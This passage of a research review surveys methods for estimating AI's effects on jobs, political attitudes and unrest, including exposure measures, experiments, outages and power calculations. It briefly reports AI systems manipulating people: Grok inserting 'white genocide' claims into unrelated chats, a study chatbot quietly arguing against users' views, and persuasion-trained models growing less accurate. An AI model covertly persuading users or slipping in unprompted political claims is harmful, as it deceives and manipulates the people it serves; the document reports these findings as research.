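Research on employment uses another method, which does not require anyone to lose access. An *exposure measure* scores each job by how much AI could affect it. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published a widely used one in 2023, based on the tasks that make up each job. They estimated that AI could affect at least half of the tasks of about 19% of American workers. Researchers combine such scores with ChatGPT's release date:

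estimated effect = (change in exposed jobs since the release) − (change in less exposed jobs since the release)

This is difference-in-differences with jobs instead of places. The score does not depend on which workers or firms later chose to use AI, which avoids one source of bias. But exposed jobs, such as programming and customer service, differ in many ways from less exposed ones, such as nursing and roofing, so parallel trends are a strong assumption.

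The best-known study of this kind is by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who call young workers possible "canaries in the coal mine". According to *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025), they found that employment of early-career workers in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. The fall was larger in jobs where people use AI to replace their work than in those where they use it to assist them. The 13% comes from the 2025 version of the study, and *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a revision from August 2026.

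Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of chatbot use in Denmark to official records of earnings and working hours, and found no detectable effect on either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that find no clear relationship between AI and overall employment. It also cites evidence that employment has fallen among young Americans in jobs exposed to AI, while holding steady or rising among older ones.

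These findings are compatible. If workers in their early twenties hold 8% of the jobs in an occupation and their employment falls by 13%, total employment in the occupation falls by about 1%. A study of all workers could easily miss a drop that small, especially if firms also hired people with more experience.

Several other studies point to a decline in junior hiring. Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini Maasoum found that American firms that had adopted AI cut early-career hiring by 22% from 2023. British firms with high exposure to AI also slowed hiring, particularly for junior positions. In January 2026, Tyler Atkinson and Shane Yamco of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas reported falling employment among young workers in highly exposed occupations. The pattern is fairly well established, at least in the United States, but its cause remains unclear.

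### Interest rates and the hiring boom

The US Federal Reserve raised interest rates from near zero in March 2022 to more than 5% by the middle of 2023. Technology companies, which employ many people in jobs exposed to AI, had been borrowing and raising money cheaply to grow, and many stopped hiring or cut staff around the time ChatGPT came out. Firms that need to save money often stop hiring beginners first, so higher interest rates alone could have reduced employment among young programmers while leaving experienced ones in place.

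An earlier hiring boom could produce the same result. In this made-up example, AI has no effect on anyone:

| Employment of young workers (2019 = 100) | 2019 | November 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 100 | 125 | 110 |
| Nurses | 100 | 105 | 108 |

Technology companies hired too many programmers during the pandemic, and their number then fell back. Since November 2022, employment has fallen by 12% among young programmers and risen by 3% among young nurses. The method would give a relative decline of about 15%, even though programmers have gained slightly more jobs than nurses since 2019.

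Brynjolfsson and his colleagues partly account for higher interest rates by comparing jobs that are more and less exposed to AI within the same firm. If expensive credit leads a firm to stop all hiring, both kinds of job are affected and the comparison remains fair. The comparison fails if the firm cancels new software projects but still needs people in its warehouse. Their finding that employment fell more in jobs where AI replaces work is harder to explain by interest rates, unless firms also cut those jobs first in any downturn.

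Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum's result has a different weakness, which is that firms choose whether to adopt AI. A firm under pressure to cut costs might both buy AI tools and stop hiring graduates.

Online freelancing gives somewhat clearer evidence, because clients hire for one task at a time and can react within weeks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which writing jobs on one platform fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. In another study, demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%. Higher interest rates would not obviously cause both changes, though investors' enthusiasm for AI might account for some of the increase in machine-learning work.

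### Conversations designed to persuade

Experiments can separate AI's effects from those of other events in late 2022. In the largest, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with one of 19 AI models. The models changed people's opinions, and training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more effective, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) had people talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the leading candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The chatbot changed their preferences more than political video advertisements typically do.

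Both experiments show that AI can persuade people when instructed to. Most chatbot users haven't asked for that, and more than 96% of the conversations in Zu's data had no political content. The results also don't imply that AI increases polarization, because a chatbot that argues for the other side's candidate may bring people closer together. One that agrees with whatever they already think may push them apart.

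Random assignment also measures a narrower effect than it may seem to. In *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, Fresh and Shin (2026) imagine an experiment that assigns people to a polite or a rude chatbot and asks about their trust in democratic institutions. A therapist assigned to the rude chatbot calms it down, while an internet troll insults it and the conversation escalates. Both receive the same treatment, but they have very different conversations because they respond to the chatbot differently.

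The experiment can therefore show the effect of being assigned to a rude chatbot. But comparing people whose conversations turned out rude with people whose conversations did not can't show the effect of a rude conversation, because personality may affect both how rude a conversation becomes and how much a person trusts institutions. This confounding arises whenever researchers analyse what people said instead of which group they were in.

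Most of these experiments involve one person and one chatbot. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) instead assigned AI tools to whole discussion groups. They put 680 Americans into groups of five to talk online about cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Some groups had no AI, and each of the others had one of four tools, such as a chatbot or suggested replies.

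People with the tools wrote longer comments, and with the chatbot the average comment grew from about 19 words to 29. But every tool led to more "dislike" reactions, and people in the groups with the chatbot or with AI-written conversation starters found the discussion less informative. Later comments were also worse, even those from people who had not used AI. An experiment that gave the tools to scattered individuals would have missed much of this spillover.

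The result fits poorly with the idea that AI made Reddit friendlier, although a dislike differs from an insult. Each condition also had only about 27 groups, and strangers discussing oats for ten minutes are unlikely to behave like regulars on a political forum.

### The planned trial

A trial called *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* appeared in the American Economic Association's registry in August 2026. Siyu Wang (2026), an economist at Villanova University, plans to ask participants what they expect from AI, then have some reflect on their economic identity, others on their cultural identity, and a third group on neither. Participants will then divide $100 among four organizations that deal with different consequences of technological change, and answer questions about policies on inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination. Despite its title, the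 trial will not measure whether AI polarizes people.

The trial could show, for example, whether people who think of themselves as workers react to AI differently from people who think of themselves as members of a cultural group. That would help explain how politicians might turn AI into a divisive issue. But the trial will not vary participants' access to AI.

Wang's experiment also has too few participants to reliably detect small effects. It has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups of 0.28 standard deviations with 600 participants, or 0.24 with 800. To detect that a treatment affects one kind of person more than another, the difference would have to be about twice as large (0.56 or 0.49 standard deviations). The six-week Facebook trial found a change in hostility between parties of about 0.03 standard deviations. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times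 as many participants, so a trial with Wang's design would need roughly 50,000 to detect one as small as Facebook's. The experiment was due to end on 1 November 2026.

### Votes, protest and violence

No study has yet measured an effect of AI on violence such as riots, hate crime or political attacks. There also appears to be no published study linking the exposure of jobs or places to AI with votes, protests or hostility between groups. The petition study comes closest to measuring collective action, and it found no change in outcomes.

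*AI and Social Media* presents a theoretical model in which platforms use AI to choose what people see. Users encounter fewer opposing views and become more polarized, and the parties then move apart to follow them. Targeted advertising adds to the effect. In the model, none of this happens when one party is dominant. Researchers could test this prediction by comparing closely contested regions with safe ones, but the model contains no measurements.

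AI could also cause unrest through unemployment, as threshing machines did among farm labourers in 1830. To show this, researchers would have to establish that AI took people's jobs and that losing those jobs made people more likely to riot. They still disagree about whether AI has taken jobs. The workers who seem most affected are young people whom firms never hired, and they are harder to count than labourers who lost their winter threshing work.

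## What the cases share, and which methods can be used early on AI

This table compares the main studies. The years run from the technology's arrival to the study's publication, although drafts sometimes circulated earlier.

| Technology | Source of variation | Outcome | Years | Main threat | Role of prior conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing press | Distance from Mainz | Protestant by 1530, 1560 and 1600 | About 560 | Anything else that fades with distance from Mainz | Not measured |
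| Competing printers | Printers' deaths | Protestant printing, reform laws | About 570 | Few cities; some printers were activists | Not measured |
| Threshing machines | Clay soil | Riots | Over 200 | Soil may have affected wages and farm size | Larger effect after more enclosure |
| Rwandan hate radio | Hills | Genocide prosecutions | 21 | Tutsi may have lived where reception was better | War everywhere, so no peaceful comparison |
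| German radio | Signal strength and a change of message | Nazi vote, antisemitic acts | About 90 | Repression began in the same weeks | Larger effect where antisemitism was older, by a disputed measure |
| VKontakte | Home cities of the founder's fellow students | Protests, hate crime | 13–14 | Closeness to Saint Petersburg | Hate crime rose most in nationalist cities |
| Twitter | A festival in 2007 | Anti-Muslim hate crime | 17 | Festival fans' counties may have reacted differently to Trump | Larger effect where hate crime was already common |
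| Mobile phones in Africa | Lightning | Protest | About 20 | Lightning also affects electricity | Effect in downturns, larger after earlier violence |
| 3G internet | Dates of arrival, lightning | Confidence in government | About 13 | Confidence may already have been falling | Not measured |
| Facebook, Instagram and X feeds | Random assignment | Political attitudes | About 20 | Short trials on long-time users | Seldom tested |
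| ChatGPT | Release date | Reddit comments | Under 4 | An unusual comparison year | Not measured |

Studies of presses and threshing machines came late mostly because economists took an interest late. For newer technologies, part of the delay was the time it took for the events to happen. VKontakte was five years old when Russians protested against the 2011 election, and Twitter was about ten when anti-Muslim hate crime rose in the counties that used it most. A careful study of Twitter in 2014 would probably have found no effect on hate crime, and it would have been right about the years it covered. In Rwanda, though, the genocide began nine months after the radio station started broadcasting. An early study of AI can only measure its effect in the circumstances that have arisen so far.

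### Divided places and hostile messages

Studies that measured earlier hostility or grievance mostly found larger effects where there was more of it. This could partly be because those places started with more unrest. If a technology raises riots by 20% everywhere, a divided town goes from 10 riots to 12 and a calm one from 2 to 2.4, so the increase is five times as large in the divided town. This could affect the threshing machine study, which counts riots, though enclosure alone was not associated with more riots. It can't explain the Russian hate crime and African protest results, which are estimated as percentages. But towns weren't divided at random, so other differences between them could explain the larger effects.

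There is stronger evidence that content decides the direction of an effect. German radio hurt the Nazis and then helped them, and Coughlin turned against Roosevelt on much the same transmitters. On X, people felt colder towards the other party when researchers added hostile posts and warmer when researchers removed them. A permanent difference between places or people can't easily produce reversals like these.

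A chatbot's message can change even faster than a radio station's. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). If researchers knew where Grok's users were, they could study such an episode the way they studied German radio, by comparing places with many and few users before and after the change.

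Other cases show neither pattern. The studies of the press did not measure prior conflict. Leaving Facebook or changing its feed hardly affected hostility between American parties, and the Reddit study has too many problems to show what effect ChatGPT had. Researchers also chose several of these cases because unrest had occurred, so the table can't show how often a new technology leads to unrest.

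### What each method could find out about AI

AI reaches people over networks that already exist, so there are no new masts or transmitters to show who has it. People have adopted it quickly, which leaves few non-users to compare. Companies often replace their models, so a study that begins in March may be measuring something different by October. AI also works inside search engines and other products, where people may use it without noticing, and the companies hold most of the usage records. Each method copes with some of these problems better than others:

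| Method | Within months | Within years | Only in retrospect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random access or encouragement | Effects on attitudes and social contact | Effects of long use, or of use by whole towns | Whether early trials predicted later unrest |
| Outages and bans | What people do without AI for hours or days | Effects on common outcomes, such as hostile posts | Effects of a long ban, if people obeyed it |
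| Staggered release | Effects of one feature on writing or web traffic | Effects on protest, if the gap in dates is long | Lasting effects of getting AI early |
| Exposure measures | Early changes in hiring | Changes in votes and protest in exposed places | Whether job losses led to unrest |
| Early adopters | Very little | Whether early users raised local use | Effects on protest and hate crime |
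| Distance or terrain | Nothing | Joint effect of the internet and AI in newly connected places | The same |

### Random access and encouragement

Randomized experiments give the quickest reliable answers. Velez and his colleagues began recruiting in June 2026 and released their results in November. They built their own chatbot service, so they controlled the model and its instructions and didn't need to ask a company for records. After 3,160 people had used the service normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned them to different conditions. Some got a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject was relevant to the conversation.

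Eight weeks of this moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from just below zero to 0.069. A single openly persuasive conversation moved views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

The effect was small partly because the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the persuasive chatbot had seen it mention basic income. The researchers then added an economics news story and suggested topics to everyone's app, which raised the share to 60%. If the arguments had no effect on people who never saw one, the effect on the others was 0.034/0.60, or about 0.057. That is still only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation, so experiments that pay people to discuss politics with a chatbot probably overestimate the effect of ordinary use.

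Researchers can also randomly take AI away. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for one day or two weeks, and enforced this by blocking more than thirty assistants. The two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations and saw more people in person. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, although only 442 people answered that survey.

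The trial did not measure politics, but more time with other people could raise or lower hostility between groups, as in the Bosnian Facebook experiment. Asking people to give up AI also has the weakness of every withdrawal study, which is that the participants have already used the technology. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that people who have never used a technology are becoming harder to find, and recommend testing added features instead. AI companies often release new features, and each one briefly creates a new group of non-users. A company could give randomly chosen towns a feature some months early.

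Some people who are offered an AI tool will not use it. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a study of customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, dealt with this by using randomly assigned access to an AI assistant as an instrument for actual use. Free subscriptions for randomly chosen people or towns would work the same way, but the first stage (the effect of the offer on use) would weaken as more people subscribed without the offer.

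### Outages and bans

Researchers can use outages to study AI's effects within weeks. Wu's public registry makes outages easier to find and sorts them by cause, so researchers can more easily exclude those caused by heavy demand. Wu's model relates each day's activity to the hours of disruption on that day and the three days before, so it can detect both a delayed fall and a later rebound. Researchers could apply the model to hostile posts, which are common enough to count by the hour.

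Riots are too rare for researchers to detect a small effect from AI outages. The 709 outages in the registry that lasted between an hour and a day total about 2,587 hours, or 108 days. In a country with one riot a day, about 108 riots would occur during that time. Even if every outage had cut off every AI user and the riots were independent of one another, researchers could reliably detect only a change of about 27% or more.

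A ban lasts longer, but people find ways round it. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) found an effect on Italian programmers' releases only in the first two working days of the ban. A study of a ban partly measures how people adjust to losing a tool, which may have little to do with how the tool affected them.

### Release dates

Companies still release some AI features at different times in different countries. Google's AI Overviews, which are AI-written summaries above its search results, reached the whole United States in May 2024 but not the European Union until early 2025. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) used this gap to compare English Wikipedia articles with the German and French articles on the same subjects. The method works only if an article's language indicates fairly well where its readers live, so the paper left out Spanish, which has many speakers in the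 United States.

An earlier release elsewhere can distort the comparison. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) used the international expansion of Google's AI summaries on 15 August 2024 as its starting date, but many Reddit users are American and had been seeing the summaries since 14 May. The summaries appeared to increase comments in ordinary Reddit communities, relative to adult ones, by 12.0% with the August date and 10.1% with the May date. The conclusion is the same here, but a smaller effect could have been missed.

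The Change.org study shows how much research can depend on a company's records. For 26 weeks before the full launch, Change.org gave its petition-writing tool only to some users. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* had to leave those weeks out because the researchers didn't know who had the tool. If Change.org chose the users at random, as companies often do in such tests, its records could have supported a much better study. The company was also still changing the tool's instructions during the test, whereas the tool stayed the same during the eleven weeks when Australia lacked it. The researchers estimated that AI wrote more than half of the petitions in countries with the tool, so its release clearly changed how people wrote petitions.

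An eleven-week gap is long enough to study how people write, but too short to study riots. Differences between languages could provide longer gaps. According to *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), countries whose languages are common in AI training data have adopted AI at about twice the rate of others. If a model suddenly improved in Tamil, AI use might rise among Tamil speakers but not among their neighbours. But the two sides of a conflict within a country are often its language groups, so they may not have followed parallel trends.

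Schools, universities and employers also adopt AI at different times. But they choose when to adopt it, and a university might buy or ban a chatbot in response to unrest on its campus.

### Exposure measures

An exposure measure for jobs becomes a measure for places when researchers combine it with local employment:

exposure of a place = sum over jobs of (share of workers in the job × exposure score of the job)

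Suppose office jobs score 0.6 and all others 0.1. A county with 30% of its workers in offices has an exposure of 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25. A county with 10% has an exposure of 0.15. Researchers can then ask whether unrest rose more in the first county after ChatGPT's release.

Economists call this a shift-share design. Park (2026), in *Shift-Share Designs in Political Science*, explains that it can be valid if either the local shares are unrelated to other causes of the outcome or there are many separate shocks that are as good as random. Studies of imports from China can use shocks to hundreds of industries. ChatGPT's release was a single shock, so researchers would have to rely on the local shares, which makes the study an ordinary difference-in-differences analysis. This would require unrest to have followed the same trend in counties full of offices as in farming counties, even though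 they differ in education, age and politics.

Researchers often don't defend such assumptions. Park found that only about half of the political science articles using the design since 2021 cited either justification. When he repeated a study of Chinese imports and European elections with the correct procedures, its findings were no longer statistically significant.

The exposure scores are also uncertain. The widely used ones by Eloundou and colleagues describe what a model could do in early 2023. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that gave the same scoring instructions to three newer models and got average scores that differed by a factor of 3.6. It also cites evidence that different exposure measures correlate weakly, and sometimes negatively, so two studies of the same area could identify different counties as exposed.

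Some of the disagreement is about how to define exposure rather than about facts. In *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), seven AI models rated 18,796 combinations of jobs and tasks. The largest difference from the 2023 scores came from the weight given to tasks that AI could do only with software no one had built yet. The new index counted fewer exposed workers than the old one when it used the 2023 weight, but more when it included only direct exposure.

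An old exposure score can still be useful if it predicts where people later used AI, which researchers would have to check against usage data. Unrest since 2023 can't have influenced such a score. *The Urban-Rural Divide in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that regional exposure is a prediction rather than observed adoption, and that commuting, migration and supply chains spread effects between regions.

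It is also unclear how long after the release an estimate still measures the same thing. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) compares courses where students could easily use ChatGPT for their work with courses where they couldn't. According to the study, the technology, students' habits and teachers' rules have all changed since 2022. An estimate for 2026 combines the effects of these changes.

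### Early adopters, distance and terrain

Unlike VKontakte or Twitter, a chatbot is useful to someone whose friends don't use it, so a few early users in a town may have had little influence on how many people use AI there now. Differences between groups that adopted AI early and late also seem to be shrinking. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reports that use among people over 35 is growing in nearly every country.

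A waiting list would be a better source of variation. If a company admitted people from it at random, early use would differ between their towns by chance. The company would have to keep the list so that researchers could later check whether the towns still differed in AI use and, years afterwards, whether they differed in protest.

Hills and distance are of almost no use for isolating the effect of AI, because terrain or lightning that delays an internet connection delays social media, online news and AI together.

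### Sixteen years to detect a 10% rise

Even with a perfect comparison, unrest may be too rare for researchers to detect an effect early. Suppose two groups of 200 counties both average 0.5 unrest events per county per year, and AI then raises the rate in one group by 10%, to 0.55. Researchers usually want *power* of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level. For that, the true difference must be about 2.8 times the standard error of its estimate.

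If events are independent, the variance of a county's yearly count equals its average, which is about 0.5. With n county-years in each group:

standard error = √(0.5/n + 0.5/n) = 1/√n

0.05 = 2.8/√n, so n = (2.8/0.05)² = 56² = 3,136

Each group has 200 counties, so collecting 3,136 county-years in each takes nearly 16 years. Allowing for the slightly higher variance in the group with AI adds most of another year. After the first year, researchers could reliably detect only a rise of about 40% or more, so finding no effect would not rule out a smaller one.

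The study would probably need to run longer, because one riot often leads to others. If this made the variance three times the average, the study would take 47 years. The calculation also assumes that both groups would have had the same rate without AI. If researchers instead compared changes in the rate, using equally long periods before and after AI, they would need about 31 years of data for each period.

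Studying more counties reduces the number of years of data needed. The United States has about 3,100 counties. If they were split into two equal groups, two years of data would be enough to detect a 10% difference in unrest, provided that events were independent and that everyone in one group used AI and no one in the other did. If instead 60% use it in one group and 40% in the other, and the effect is proportional to use, the difference falls to 2%. Detecting a difference one fifth as large takes 25 times as much data, or about 50 years for the whole country.

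### Attitudes and jobs as early indicators

Attitudes are much easier to measure because everyone has them. In the example above, about 61% of the counties would have no event in a typical year, while a survey gets an answer from every participant. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 1,570 people in each group, and fewer if researchers have surveyed the same people before. In the basic income experiment, 2,566 people completed the final survey. Groups of that size would ordinarily give a standard error of about 0.040, but Velez and colleagues report 0.018, probably because they could adjust for earlier answers. Without adjustment, they would have needed about five times as many people for the same precision.

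Job losses are also common enough that researchers could tell a real increase from chance. If 2,000 people in a county lose their jobs in a normal year, chance alone would usually change that number by about 45, while a 10% rise would add 200. In practice, one factory closure can eliminate hundreds of jobs, so researchers would still need data from many counties, but they could have an answer within a year or two.

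Both indicators can mislead. VKontakte apparently increased support for the Russian government as well as protests against it, so someone who measured only attitudes would have expected fewer protests.

Using job losses to predict unrest has a similar weakness. Suppose AI raises unemployment in a county by 2 points, and earlier factory closures raised riots by 3% for each point of unemployment they added. The predicted rise in riots is 6%, but only if people react to AI as they did to factory closures. People who lose their jobs may move away or give up on politics, and others may riot because they fear losing the jobs they still have. Measuring only job losses would also miss any effect of AI on propaganda or organizing.

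Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing an indicator closer to the outcome. If peaceful protests are ten times as common as violent events, researchers could detect a 10% rise in protests in less than two years, compared with nearly sixteen for violent events. They should also record the indicators and the unrest in the same places so they can later check whether the indicators predicted the unrest.

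### Conflict records and release schedules

The record of conflict before adoption is the hardest data to replace. For ChatGPT, that period ended in November 2022, but researchers can still reconstruct much of the record from police files, newspapers and old surveys. For newer products, and in places where few people use AI, they can still measure conflict directly before adoption. They should record small incidents, such as threats, by town and week. They should also keep the original reports, because much of the software that counts protests relies on news coverage, and an upgrade to the software could look like a rise in unrest.

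Companies would need to record which models and features they offered in each country and language, and when, including those tested on only some users. Without these records, researchers could not later separate a change in the model from a change in its users. The records would reveal far less about individuals than conversations do.

### Usage data

The most accessible usage data come from OpenAI. *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) is free for anyone to download and reuse. The data are based on a sample of messages from July 2024 to September 2026 and include a ranking of countries by messages per person (OpenAI, *Signals individual data*, 2026). The series begins 20 months after ChatGPT's release and leaves out business accounts and the programming tool Codex. Country figures are useful for studying where AI spread, but a study of riots would need figures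 for towns or counties.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes a pilot in which outside researchers chose their own questions to study using conversations with its chatbot, Claude. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organization METR each analysed about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Claude sorted the conversations into categories, and the researchers saw only the totals. They were free to publish results Anthropic disliked. But no one could read the conversations, so classification errors were hard to catch, and Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive to run. Two months of totals also can't show how a place changed after it adopted AI.

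Other schemes rely on promises or law. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, leading AI companies made a voluntary commitment to publish anonymized, aggregated information about how people use their systems, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further by letting approved researchers request data for studies of systemic risks, which include harm to elections and public security. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that this will apply to ChatGPT, which the European Commission classified as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. OpenAI's obligations begin in January 2027. ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million users in the EU, but it is unclear how far the rules extend to conversations that don't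 search the web.

Researchers can also ask users to donate their chat histories. *Beyond Red Teaming*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, recommends this over software that copies conversations from people's screens. Such software is expensive to build and almost useless on phones. Donors may differ from other users because they choose to take part, but their histories could cover the period before unexpected unrest.

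### Analysis plans

Once the unrest has happened, researchers can choose among many exposure scores, comparison groups and dates, and some combination will probably show an effect. They can prevent this by registering a public plan before they see the outcomes. The plan should name the version of the exposure score, the places and events to count, the placebo tests, and the method for handling similarities between neighbouring places. For the VKontakte study, a plan could have specified whether to use straight-line or driving distances.

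The plan should also state the smallest effect the study could detect, as Wang's registration does for the trial on economic and cultural identity. For the 400 counties above, that effect would be 40% after one year and about 20% after four.
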